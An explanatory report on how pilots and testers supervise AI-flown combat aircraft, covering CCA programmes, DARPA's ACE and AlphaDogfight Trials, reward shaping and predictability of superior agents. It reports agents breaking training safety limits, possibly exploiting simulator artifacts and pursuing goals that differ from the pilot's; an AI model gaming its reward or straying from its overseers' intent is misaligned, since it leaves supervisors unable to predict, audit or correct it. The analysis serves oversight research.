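# Human trust and oversight of AI tactics in military aviation

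## AI-flown combat aircraft and the people who supervise them

An AI-flown combat aircraft is a military aircraft in which trained software, instead of a pilot, chooses the manoeuvres and sometimes the tactics. Some are ordinary fighters with a pilot on board. Others are uncrewed, such as the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that the US Air Force is now buying, which flies with crewed fighters and carries out orders from a human. As of December 2026, the United States has two CCA designs in production, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab has let its own software fly a Gripen E fighter through mock long-range engagements. People supervise the software in all of these cases, but what they can see and how long they have to act vary a lot.

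Pilots divide air combat by distance. Within visual range, the fight is usually a dogfight, a turning contest in which each side tries to aim a gun or short-range missile at the other. Johnsen (2026) explains in *Saab*, a Norwegian news report on the Gripen trials, that beyond visual range the opponent is so far away that the pilot has to rely on sensors. At that distance the aircraft fight with radar and longer-range missiles, and much depends on which side detects the other first and when each side shoots and turns away. A pilot watching an AI agent fly a dogfight can look out of the canopy and judge the geometry, but has very little time. At long range the pilot has more time, but the opponent is a symbol on a display, and the pilot's picture of the fight comes largely from the same sensors that feed the software.

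### Agents, policies and training

Engineers call the trained software an agent. Its core is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent senses into an action. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programs, lists the inputs and outputs of Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing. The inputs are the aircraft's own radar and avionics data, a combined picture from sources such as an airborne early-warning aircraft, the mission plan with its rules of engagement, and tasks from command. The outputs are navigation and manoeuvres, the engagement of targets, and messages over the data link. A neural network computes the outputs from the inputs. No engineer wrote a line of code telling it to turn away at a given moment, so nobody can look up the reason for the turn.

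The numbers come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent flies a simulated engagement, and the simulator returns a numerical reward at each step or at the end, high for outcomes the developers want, such as a win, and low for those they don't. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher reward more likely, and the agent flies again. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over an engagement of T steps. The reward doesn't reflect whether a human pilot would recognise the resulting manoeuvre unless somebody includes that in it. Centaur learns by self-play, practising against versions of itself. According to Nilsson, Helsing delivered a new version every week after three or four days of training, each with about 30 years of virtual flying behind it. Saab has since moved to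 much faster computers, and no human will watch more than a small fraction of the flights they simulate. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that they can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period that earlier machines needed for 1,200 runs.

### Trust, and the human's place in the loop

In this field, trust is a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. Trustworthiness is how well the agent performs in that situation. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness.

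If an agent wins half of its engagements against a good human pilot, a supervisor who expects it to win nine in ten will leave it alone when they ought to step in. A supervisor who expects it to win one in ten will switch it off in fights it would have won, or never send it at all. Both supervisors' trust is badly calibrated, but only the second should trust the agent more. The definition also makes trustworthiness depend on the situation. An agent that does well one-against-one inside a marked box of airspace may do badly in a crowded fight with jammed radar, so a pilot's trust can become badly calibrated when the situation changes, even if the pilot trusts the agent as much as before.

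A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. These terms fit particular functions better than whole aircraft. Helsing (2025) reported that in the 2025 Gripen flights with Centaur, the agent had full control of the manoeuvring but gave its fire commands to the pilot. The pilot was therefore on the loop for the flying and, it seems, in the loop for the shooting during the same few minutes. A pilot can approve each missile shot because shots are few, but having to approve every turn would leave the pilot doing most of the work of flying. Humans therefore nearly always supervise manoeuvres from on the loop, which works only if they can tell in time that something is wrong.

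### The division of labour in Air Combat Evolution

The most explicit plan for dividing work between humans and AI came from the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE* describes a hierarchy in which a human may handle higher-level functions by setting the overall strategy of an engagement, selecting and ranking targets, and choosing the weapon. The agent handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. A pilot who has handed over those details can attend to the wider battle and direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, acting more as a mission commander than as the operator of one machine.

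Pilots can supervise an AI-flown aircraft only if they are willing to let the AI fly it, so DARPA made trust a research target and chose the dogfight as the test problem. It planned to build trust in fights within visual range before moving on to fights beyond it, through experiments of increasing realism that ran from the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials to flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because more trust is appropriate for pilots who trust an agent too little but not for those who already trust it too much.

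ACE's split between human strategy and AI tactics is appealing because a human who sets the goals may not need an explanation of each manoeuvre. But strategy and tactics are hard to separate, especially at long range, where turning towards one aircraft and away from another largely amounts to choosing a target. Newer agents also do more than tactics. Helsing describes Centaur as planning, manoeuvring and engaging adversaries as well as evading threats. AIN lists area assessment, area denial and battle damage assessment among the tasks of Saab's own agents, and these look more like judgements ACE would have left to a person than like flying the aircraft. An agent's unfamiliar tactics can therefore include some decisions that the human believed they had kept.

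### Three kinds of supervisor

The safety pilot sits in the aircraft that the agent is flying. When Centaur flew a Gripen E above the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing says, a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with it. A safety pilot has the cockpit displays, a view outside, the physical feel of the aircraft and a way to switch the agent off. They have seconds to decide, and their own life depends on the decision. They have enough information to judge whether the aircraft is about to do something dangerous. Judging whether a strange turn is good tactics is harder, and being aboard doesn't help much. A CCA has no seat for a safety pilot, so evidence from flights with one aboard comes from an arrangement that the uncrewed fleet can't reproduce.

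The fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft must also fly their own. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) reports that CCAs respond to intent-based commands, meaning the pilot states what they want done and the software works out how to fly it. Anduril, which makes one of the two designs, deliberately avoided "putting a stick and throttle in a box". The directing pilot therefore can't simply take manual control, and knows only as much about the software's plans as the data link carries and the display shows.

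How much information to show a supervising pilot is still an open design question. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers flew a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58 drones under autonomous control. They mainly wanted to study the pilot's workload and awareness, and the test led them to recommend ways to show the agent's intent and status in the cockpit. The agents had to request permission before each simulated shot. This gives the directing pilot a veto over weapons, but the pilot needs a good understanding of the situation to use it well. In *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned in December 2026 that connecting everything may overwhelm pilots with data.

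Testers, and the commanders who rely on their findings, judge the agent before and after it flies. They have days or weeks, recordings of what happened, and a simulator in which to run it again, but they cannot intervene in an engagement in progress. In Project Beyond, the Centaur trials on the Gripen, Saab tested each weekly version in its own simulators and passed the findings back to Helsing. Saab (2025) reported that on the 3 June flight the team set Centaur against a real Gripen D, varied the starting distances and speeds, and cut off the data from the command-and-control system to see how robust the agent was. A pilot in combat cannot repeat a situation with one condition changed, as a tester can.

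Major Trent McMullen, who leads work on advanced capabilities at the Eglin test squadron, told a forum covered by Aerospace America that trust will require the ability to interrogate agents after missions and learn why they made particular decisions, much as instructors question pilots in a debrief. But the panel conceded that this is difficult with opaque "black-box" models. A pilot can answer the question, truthfully or not, whereas someone has to construct a neural network's explanation from outside and then find out whether it is right.

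All of these people also have to deal with software that keeps changing. Helsing's weekly versions are an extreme case, and are used in development rather than in service, but the US Air Force has built frequent change into its purchasing. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (US Air Force) describes buying mission software separately from the aircraft, from a pool of six companies, any of which may receive licences over six years. In February 2026 an Anduril aircraft flew a series of test tasks under Hivemind, an agent from the company Shield AI, then switched to Anduril's own software in the same sortie and repeated the tasks. This was an impressive demonstration of open architecture, but such switching also means that a pilot can't tell from the airframe which agent is flying the aircraft, and that experience with one agent may not carry over to the next.

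### Where things stand in December 2026

On 17 June 2026, the US Air Force announced production contracts for its first two CCA designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). In its own statement, the service said it aims for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, and expects to choose a main supplier of mission software for this first batch by summer 2027. In September, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink set an intermediate goal of 500 aircraft by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). None is in operational service yet. Trevithick expects the aircraft to enter service around the end of the decade, with F-22 pilots the first to direct them from the air. The Air Force has therefore ordered the aircraft before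 choosing the main software to fly them, and the pilots who will have to anticipate that software's behavior can't yet have flown with the finished version.

Sweden has gone further with agents in a crewed fighter. The 2025 trials with Centaur went from start to first flight in less than six months. Nilsson's slides describe two missile-armed aircraft confined to a set combat area, each supported by an early-warning aircraft outside it. As of May 2025, Nilsson put the results at "50/50" and left open how the agent would do after another 150 years of virtual training. Because the trials covered only a handful of engagements under controlled conditions, they support Helsing's claim of "human-level" ability only for fights of that kind.

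In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) carries the company's text, which states that an agent autonomously controlled the Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range, after training in simulation against defined objectives. By then, AIN reports, Saab had been testing its agents on the aircraft for around two years, and Nilsson told journalists that they were ready for operational deployment. On this account, the remaining step is for the Swedish procurement agency and air force to absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years."

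The manufacturer judges its own product "ready", but the customer still has to make its own judgement. Nilsson's 2025 slides ended with a list of matters to discuss, including "Tactics?... Air Force or Industry?" Air forces have traditionally developed their own tactics and taught them to their pilots. When tactics come from a company's training runs, an air force may first encounter them while testing the software.

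### Anticipating and auditing

A supervisor might feel reassured if a pilot can anticipate the agent's actions or if someone can audit them. To anticipate them, the pilot needs a mental model of what the agent does and when it succeeds or fails, and must be able to use that model in the seconds before a manoeuvre. Auditing means checking the agent's behaviour against evidence before, during or after flight. The auditor need not be a pilot or have predicted any particular move.

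Pilots can anticipate an agent's manoeuvres without an audit of its performance, and either is possible without the other. A pilot who has flown forty practice missions beside the same version of an agent may know well which way it will turn but not what it does once the data link drops. A test team with a hundred thousand simulated engagements may know how often the agent loses with the link down, while its turns still surprise the pilot in the next aircraft. The safety pilot and the directing pilot need some ability to anticipate the agent because they have to act before they know the outcome. A commander can manage with less if the audit is good. ACE's division of labour has to rest on anticipation or audit, so pilots who can't anticipate the manoeuvres need someone else's audit to justify handing over the flying.

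## How trained agents arrive at tactics that pilots do not recognise

Fighter pilots learn manoeuvres from other pilots, who also pass on safety rules and strong opinions about which tactics are foolish. An agent learns none of this unless its developers build it into the training. It learns the tactics that scored well in one simulator, with the controls it had and the opponents it trained against. When an agent flies in a way that pilots find strange, the cause is usually in that set-up.

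### How training produces a tactic

A simulator keeps a running description of the fight, called the state. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 agent that Lockheed Martin entered in those trials. At each step, the agent received its own position, velocity, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health (a score that falls with each hit). It then output an action, which consisted of settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator calculated where both aircraft went next and returned a new state and a reward, 50 times per simulated second.

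The actions available to an agent limit how unfamiliar its tactics can be. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) proposed a long-range agent with six actions that pilots already have names for: patrol, commit to a target, abort, break away from a missile, fire, and support a missile in flight. The agent's timing could surprise a pilot, but each action would be familiar. An agent that moves the control surfaces 50 times a second can combine those movements into manoeuvres that pilots have no name for.

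The AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded an agent only for damage, which it did by keeping its nose pointed at the opponent at close range. An untrained agent flying at random almost never manages this, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) lists all the rewards for its simulated dogfighters. The attack policy loses 5 points for crashing or being shot down and 0.1 for every shot. A kill earns 4.5 cos ω + 5.5, where ω is the attacker's angle away from the position directly behind the target. A kill from directly behind is therefore worth 10 points and one from directly in front is worth 1. Both destroy the enemy, so the nine-point difference reflects human doctrine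 that the researchers wrote into the reward.

After a batch of flights, the learning algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected from that state. This number is the action's advantage, A. The algorithm then adjusts the network. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, Selmonaj and colleagues' algorithm seeks the highest average value of

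ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)²

where ε is a small number that the developers set. For one action taken alone, this expression peaks at ρ = 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and at ρ = 1 − ε if it is negative. With ε at 0.2, say, an action that went well becomes about 20% more likely, and one that went badly about 20% less. Nothing in the formula depends on why the action went well.

Some algorithms also reward an agent for varying its actions. Lockheed Martin's agent maximised the expected sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H (the entropy) measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much H counts. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying actions that look unpromising, including ones an instructor would discourage.

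An agent's tactics depend as much on its opponents as on its rewards. Self-play freezes one copy of the agent while another learns to beat it, then swaps them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent can overfit to that one opponent and forget how to beat its own earlier versions. The usual remedy is to train against a pool of past versions, choosing the harder ones more often. Selmonaj and colleagues work up to a pool of opponents in stages. Their agent first faces an opponent that flies to random points, then one that chases it, then a copy of itself, and finally a league of attackers, position-seekers and evaders. No member of such a league flies like a person unless somebody scripts it to, so the agent can become very good at beating opponents that no pilot has ever met.

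### Four designs, from fixed rules to learned control

Some combat agents do not learn their tactics this way. Entrants in the AlphaDogfight Trials ranged from rule-based systems to pure machine learning. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the ACE programme for DARPA during the trials, drew on that experience to compare four designs in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), a briefing on testing AI for aviation.

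| Design | How it chooses | Explainability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Set formulas, as in a traditional autopilot | Very high | None |
| Expert system | A larger body of rules written from experts' knowledge | Good | Limited |
| End-to-end learning | One trained network, from state to controls | Very little | High |
| Hierarchical hybrid | Learned policies combined with a hierarchy or rules | Some | Some |

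These are one experienced officer's judgements on a slide, not measurements, but the pattern has a simple explanation. If a person wrote every response, somebody can look up the reason for it, and no single response will be new to its author. Written rules are still an imperfect record of what pilots know. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) point out in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that knowledge can be lost between the interview with the expert and the finished program. Javorsek also notes that the work of designing and testing an expert system grows exponentially with the number of states it takes in. End-to-end learning moves that work into simulated training.

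Javorsek argued that hybrids give the best of both worlds. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents hierarchy as an answer to the black-box problem, because people can analyse each component separately. This is true only up to a point, and Lockheed Martin's agent illustrates the limits.

### Inside a hierarchical agent

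Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had three low-level policies, each able to fly a whole fight, and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The team trained the low-level policies for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. In 100 fights against each of three test opponents, the version that entered the final won 64 and lost 15 against the first, won 62 and lost 26 against the second, and won 65 and lost 16 against the third.

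The policies differed mainly in their rewards. The "control zone" policy was rewarded for staying in a cone behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent cannot shake it off. Fighter pilots helped design this reward, and any pilot would recognise its aim. For the two "shooter" policies, one aggressive and one conservative, the developers replaced the term for good dogfighting geometry with a simpler one for pointing the nose at the opponent, so both learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Only the control-zone policy had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only in a chase from behind, to stop the agent overshooting.

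An observer can read the selector's choices directly. Pope and colleagues plotted which policy was active throughout a fight and found that the mix changed with the opponent. A pilot who knows that the aggressive shooter policy is active knows roughly what to expect for the next moment. That doesn't explain why the policy is rolling the aircraft right, because the policy is itself a neural network with 12,288 hidden units.

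The same agent could also fly the same fight differently on different hardware. Identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million when they ran on another type of graphics chip, probably because the chips round numbers differently. These differences compounded fifty times a second, enough to reverse the results of some fights. The team fixed this by cutting the state values to six decimal places and the actions to two.

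### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight companies and institutes, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, had less than a year to prepare agents for the final, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland hosted online on 18–20 August 2020. The agents fought scripted opponents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four competed in a knockout round, and the winner then fought a human pilot.

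In the contest, two F-16s fought each other with guns only for at most 300 seconds. To score a hit, an agent had to keep the opponent within about one degree of its nose at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. Damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, rising from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, and there was no damage inside 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, known as the hard deck. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision, and nothing in these rules penalised an agent for coming closer than 500 feet, though it gained nothing by doing so.

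The simulator gave the agents the exact position and motion of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Aviation Week's *DARPA* adds that the human pilot had a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, and felt no g-forces. But the agent was limited to what a person could do in an F-16, according to DIGIT, and unlike the pilot, it could not learn during the event.

Heron Systems, a small company, won the knockout by beating Lockheed Martin in the final. It had trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents that had different rewards and controlled the aircraft in different ways. Falco then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, known only by the call sign Banger. The fights lasted about ten minutes in total, and Banger never got a shot on target. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of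 Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the wins to "aggressive and precise maneuvers".

Falco's usual opening was to turn straight towards the opponent, fire as the two aircraft closed, and swerve at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. With this tactic it scored 213 kills against other agents and was killed 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which called the plan "unimaginable for human pilots". Human pilots seem to have thought of it, though, because US training rules forbid it. The rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and ban gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out firing nose to nose. They are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. According to Javorsek, both aircraft in the final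 "routinely" broke these limits.

Banger thought that following the rules in practice builds habits that make a pilot uncomfortable putting the aircraft where it "might run into something else", and that the agent exploited this discomfort. Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights, tried to evade its head-on attacks, and survived longer as the rounds went on. In the fifth fight, Banger changed approach. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* describes the F-16 sweeping away from Falco in high-g turns to gain distance. Banger also took the fight downwards. This could have worked, because Heron's earlier agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had spent its preparation for the final fixing that flaw, and Falco won again. Banger said afterwards that it would show "a lack of integrity" to claim not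 to trust the agent's fine aiming.

Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. The two companies' agents had different designs but arrived at much the same tactic. These weren't fully independent discoveries, because the agents had fought each other in earlier rounds and Lockheed Martin trained partly against imitations of its rivals. Still, the agreement suggests that the head-on attack came more from the scoring and the perfect information than from any quirk of Heron's network. The result is therefore weak evidence about fights under other conditions. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), the DARPA commentator Justin Mock limited the claim to "this limited area, in this specific scenario".

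### New manoeuvres for the X-31

Machine-generated fighter tactics are much older than deep learning. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a project that used a learning classifier system to develop manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental aircraft that could keep manoeuvring at steep angles where an ordinary wing would have stalled. The system holds a population of if-then rules that control the aircraft in simulated fights, and a genetic algorithm recombines the successful rules into new ones. It found ways to use the X-31's abilities against a conventional fighter.

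Smith and colleagues built their system to discover tactics, not to fly the aircraft, so people could assess each manoeuvre at leisure. Fighter test pilots liked the results but noticed that the opponent always followed the same strategy. A manoeuvre that beats a predictable enemy may fail against one who adapts, so the researchers let both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but it was hard to tell whether either was getting better, because each side's improvement cancelled the other's. The researchers called this the red queen effect. The same problem arises in self-play today, where an agent that wins half its fights against a copy of itself may be very good or very bad.

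### Four causes of strangeness

A tactic can look strange because the reward doesn't penalise one of its drawbacks, because the agent has abilities that humans lack, because the simulator has a flaw, or because it is a good tactic that pilots had missed. Several of these causes can apply to the same manoeuvre.

A missing penalty is the easiest case to show with arithmetic. In an invented example, a head-on pass kills the opponent 60% of the time, gets the agent shot down 10% of the time and ends in a collision 5% of the time. A conventional approach gives 45% kills and 10% losses. The remaining fights end without a result and score zero.

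| | Kill | Shot down | Collision | Value if any loss is −1 | Value if a collision is −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on pass | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Conventional approach | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If a kill scores +1 and every loss scores −1, the head-on pass is worth 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45, and training will favour it. If the penalty for a collision is raised to 5, the value drops to 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.25, and training will favour the conventional approach instead. The preference switches at a collision penalty of 3, with no change to the aircraft, the physics or the learning algorithm.

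The right penalty for a collision isn't obvious. In peacetime practice, a collision can kill two pilots from the same air force. In war, an uncrewed aircraft that rams a crewed fighter trades a cheap machine for an expensive one and its pilot. A commander might score that as a kill plus a loss, or zero, which would raise the value of the head-on pass to 0.50. Banger took a similar view, saying that in real combat "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". Whether Falco's usual attack was reckless therefore depends on who is aboard and what the fight is for. Developers settle that question when they write the reward, even if they do so without realising it.

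A tactic that is poor for a human pilot can be good for an agent with abilities humans lack. In a head-on pass, the target crosses the gunsight for a very short time. Mock credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability", which Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, attributed to smooth control. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals did so 50 times, so it had to commit to a path that would keep the target in the cone. Bell said that in nose-to-nose exchanges with Lockheed Martin's agent, fractions of a second decided who took more damage. A pilot who avoids such shots may be judging their own chances correctly. But some of Falco's advantage came from the simulator's perfect information, and an agent that has to rely on radar would not necessarily aim so well.

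Simulator flaws are harder to see from outside, because an agent that exploits one looks the same as an agent that has found a good tactic. The Next Web (2020) quotes Javorsek's warning that Falco might have been latching on to some "weird digital artifact". One known simplification was the "gun" in the trials, a cone that did damage whenever it touched the target, so the teams didn't have to train their agents when to pull the trigger. Real shells take time to arrive, scatter on the way and run out. Simulator errors can also distort the expected reward. If the cost of a collision is 5 and the simulator produces collisions in 2% of head-on passes instead of the true 5%, the pass appears to be worth 0.40 and the agent prefers it, even though its developers set the cost correctly.

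The fourth cause is real discovery, which people tend to hope for after AlphaGo's unexpected moves at Go. The X-31 work is a fair candidate, since test pilots examined the manoeuvres and approved. Companies claim more, as when the founder of Shield AI says in FlightGlobal's *‘It will improvise’* that its dogfighting software has developed new tactics that no human pilot would be likely to use. That may well be true, but a human's reluctance to fly a manoeuvre is equally good evidence for all four causes.

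### Learned air combat in 2025 and 2026

Pilots can find learned tactics familiar. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents for two-against-two fights beyond visual range. They started with a behaviour tree, a branching set of expert-written rules, and substituted a learned policy only for the part that handles the engagement. The experts' rules still controlled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and formation flying. Each team earned a shared reward for pointing its aircraft at opponents that were pointing away. Although nobody had programmed the agents to cooperate, fighter pilots from the Brazilian Air Force who watched recordings identified mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting, all familiar from their own training.

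This is encouraging, but the set-up left the policy little room to do anything pilots would not recognise. It chose only a heading and a speed, and held each choice for about five seconds. The aircraft stayed at 25,000 feet, and the reward was a formula for something pilots already value. The opponents followed fixed rules, and Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may have overfitted to them. The X-31's test pilots had raised a similar objection a quarter of a century earlier. The pilots in this study also judged the behaviour by eye, so the fact that it looked familiar does not show that they could have predicted it.

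Other groups have simulated larger fights. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025), agents with a learned commander, which switches between attacking, seeking position and fleeing, win 80% of ten-against-ten fights. Their opponents choose among the same three behaviours at fixed rates of 40%, 40% and 20%, so the win rate measures how much it helps to choose well among them, not how well the agents would fight a human squadron.

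Some developers are deliberately giving their agents less guidance. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design describes a three-day flight test of agents trained with minimal reward shaping. The agents positioned themselves between a fighter and its target so precisely that the radar never got a track on the fighter. Sparse rewards make unfamiliar tactics more likely because they leave out the developers' preferences. They do not ensure the best possible tactics, contrary to the article's claim, because the search can still settle on mediocre ones.

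Agents are also starting to fly without the perfect information they had in 2020. *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors* reports that an agent on ACE's X-62A has flown 27 intercepts of a live target using data from an operational sensor.

The clearest recent case of an unfamiliar manoeuvre in a real aircraft comes from the same jet. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. They randomly varied the simulated physics, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range. They picked at least five of the dozens of agents to fly against simulated missiles with a crew aboard, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points.

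The agents mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes they did things that Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, didn't recognise as traditional missile evasion. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, told Aerospace America about a flight he called "extremely nauseating", in which the agent needed to turn left. A pilot would bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, so the crew floated out of their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

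People dislike negative g, so an agent that isn't penalised for discomfort could easily arrive at a turn like this. The turn might also result from a quirk of the simulated missile, or be a better way to evade a real one. The team was testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft, and some of the missiles were impossible to evade. The flights could therefore confirm that the agent would make the turn in the real aircraft, but not whether the turn was effective.

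## What pilots can predict about an agent that flies better than they do

The crew who floated out of their seats during Have Remy knew the agent was trying to evade a missile, but they did not recognise its turn as a normal way to do so. A pilot can be right about an agent's aim and wrong about its next move, so "predictable" can mean at least four things.

| What the pilot predicts | Example | What the pilot has to know |
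|---|---|---|
| The next control input | It will roll right now | How the policy responds to this exact state |
| The plan | It will go round to the north and attack from behind | Its task and its habits |
| The outcome | It will win and survive | Its goal, and its competence in this situation |
| The limits | It will stay above 5,000 feet | What holds it there, and whether that works |

When pilots say they know what a wingman will do, they usually mean they know the plan. A flight leader doesn't know how far a wingman is about to move the stick, and rarely needs to. An agent's control inputs are in one sense easier to predict than a person's, because a second computer running the same network on the same sensor data will produce nearly the same output, but no pilot can do that calculation in their head. Limits are different because a pilot can rely on them without knowing anything about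 tactics. For example, a limit that reliably keeps the aircraft above 5,000 feet does so whatever the agent is attempting.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, explained in two essays from 2008 how someone can know what a process will achieve without knowing its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but can predict before getting in that it will reach the airport. Yudkowsky doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but the prediction does require that the friend wants to get to the airport, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there.

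*Expected Creative Surprises* adds a reason why people can't predict every step that a more skilled person or agent will take. Suppose a weak chess player could predict every move that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make. The weak player could then play as well as Kasparov by making the predicted move in each position. Since the weak player can't play that well, they can't predict every move. But they can predict that Kasparov will win and rule out some moves, such as one that allows an immediate checkmate.

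With a sufficiently capable agent, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* later named this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor had once told Vinge that nobody could write the kind of story he was attempting, about a human with amplified intelligence.

A weak chess player can be sure that Kasparov will win without knowing which moves he will make. Yudkowsky explains this by imagining a computer opponent that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the weak player assigns to Kasparov's possible moves. On any single turn, the weak player finds the computer and Kasparov equally hard to predict, yet would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. To predict the winner, the weak player must therefore rely not just on the move probabilities but also on the belief that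 Kasparov chooses moves because they lead to a win.

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. A player who faces 37 legal moves can achieve this perfectly by giving each a probability of 1/37. A pilot can do the same by giving 25% each to an agent breaking left, right, up or down, but that forecast doesn't help the pilot decide where to fly. A pilot who says "70% left" and is right 70% of the time is equally well calibrated but much better informed. Yudkowsky calls this added informativeness "discrimination".

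### Where air combat differs from chess

A chess player who knows the right move can make it, but a pilot who knows the right maneuver must also be able to fly it. After watching Falco's earlier fights, Banger expected head-on attacks and lost anyway, apparently in part because Falco could aim during a pass too brief for a human to do so. A pilot may therefore be able to predict a superior agent quite well if its advantage lies in execution rather than choice of tactics, which makes the outlook for wingmen better than the chess argument suggests. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed problems in which people already know the best play, and flying home at a set altitude comes close to being one.

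An agent that is hard to predict is not necessarily competent. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent could search among strategies that humans find hard to think about and still be less competent than a human overall.

Predicting the outcome assumes that the pilot knows the agent's goal and that the agent is competent to reach it in this situation. Both assumptions are easy to justify in chess, because the rules define a win and Kasparov had a long record at exactly the same game.

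An air combat agent may have been trained to pursue a different outcome from the one the pilot wants. A pilot might want a drone to keep two enemy fighters busy for ten minutes and return with missiles left. If training rewarded only kills, a pilot who assumes that the agent shares their goal will confidently predict the wrong outcome. Intent-based commands make prediction harder because they allow the goal to change in flight. The pilot then also has to know how the software translated the command into a task.

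A pilot can try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. As Arbital describes, if an agent's actions keep leading to the same result, that result is probably its goal. This inference fails when two goals have produced the same results so far. Suppose an agent always stayed near its leader in training. The reward may have valued protecting the leader, or the simulated enemies may have always attacked the leader and the agent stayed close to get kills. The flights would look identical until the enemies went somewhere else.

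The premise about competence is the weaker of the two. A reader who replied to *Belief in Intelligence* compared the argument to a thermostat. Anyone who sets one to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the device corrects for whatever happens. The reader saw nothing more mysterious in predicting that Kasparov will beat an ordinary master, since his record shows that he beats them. The comparison makes the argument less mysterious, but it also shows the argument's limit, because on the coldest night in ten years the heating may run at full power and the room still drop to 14°C.

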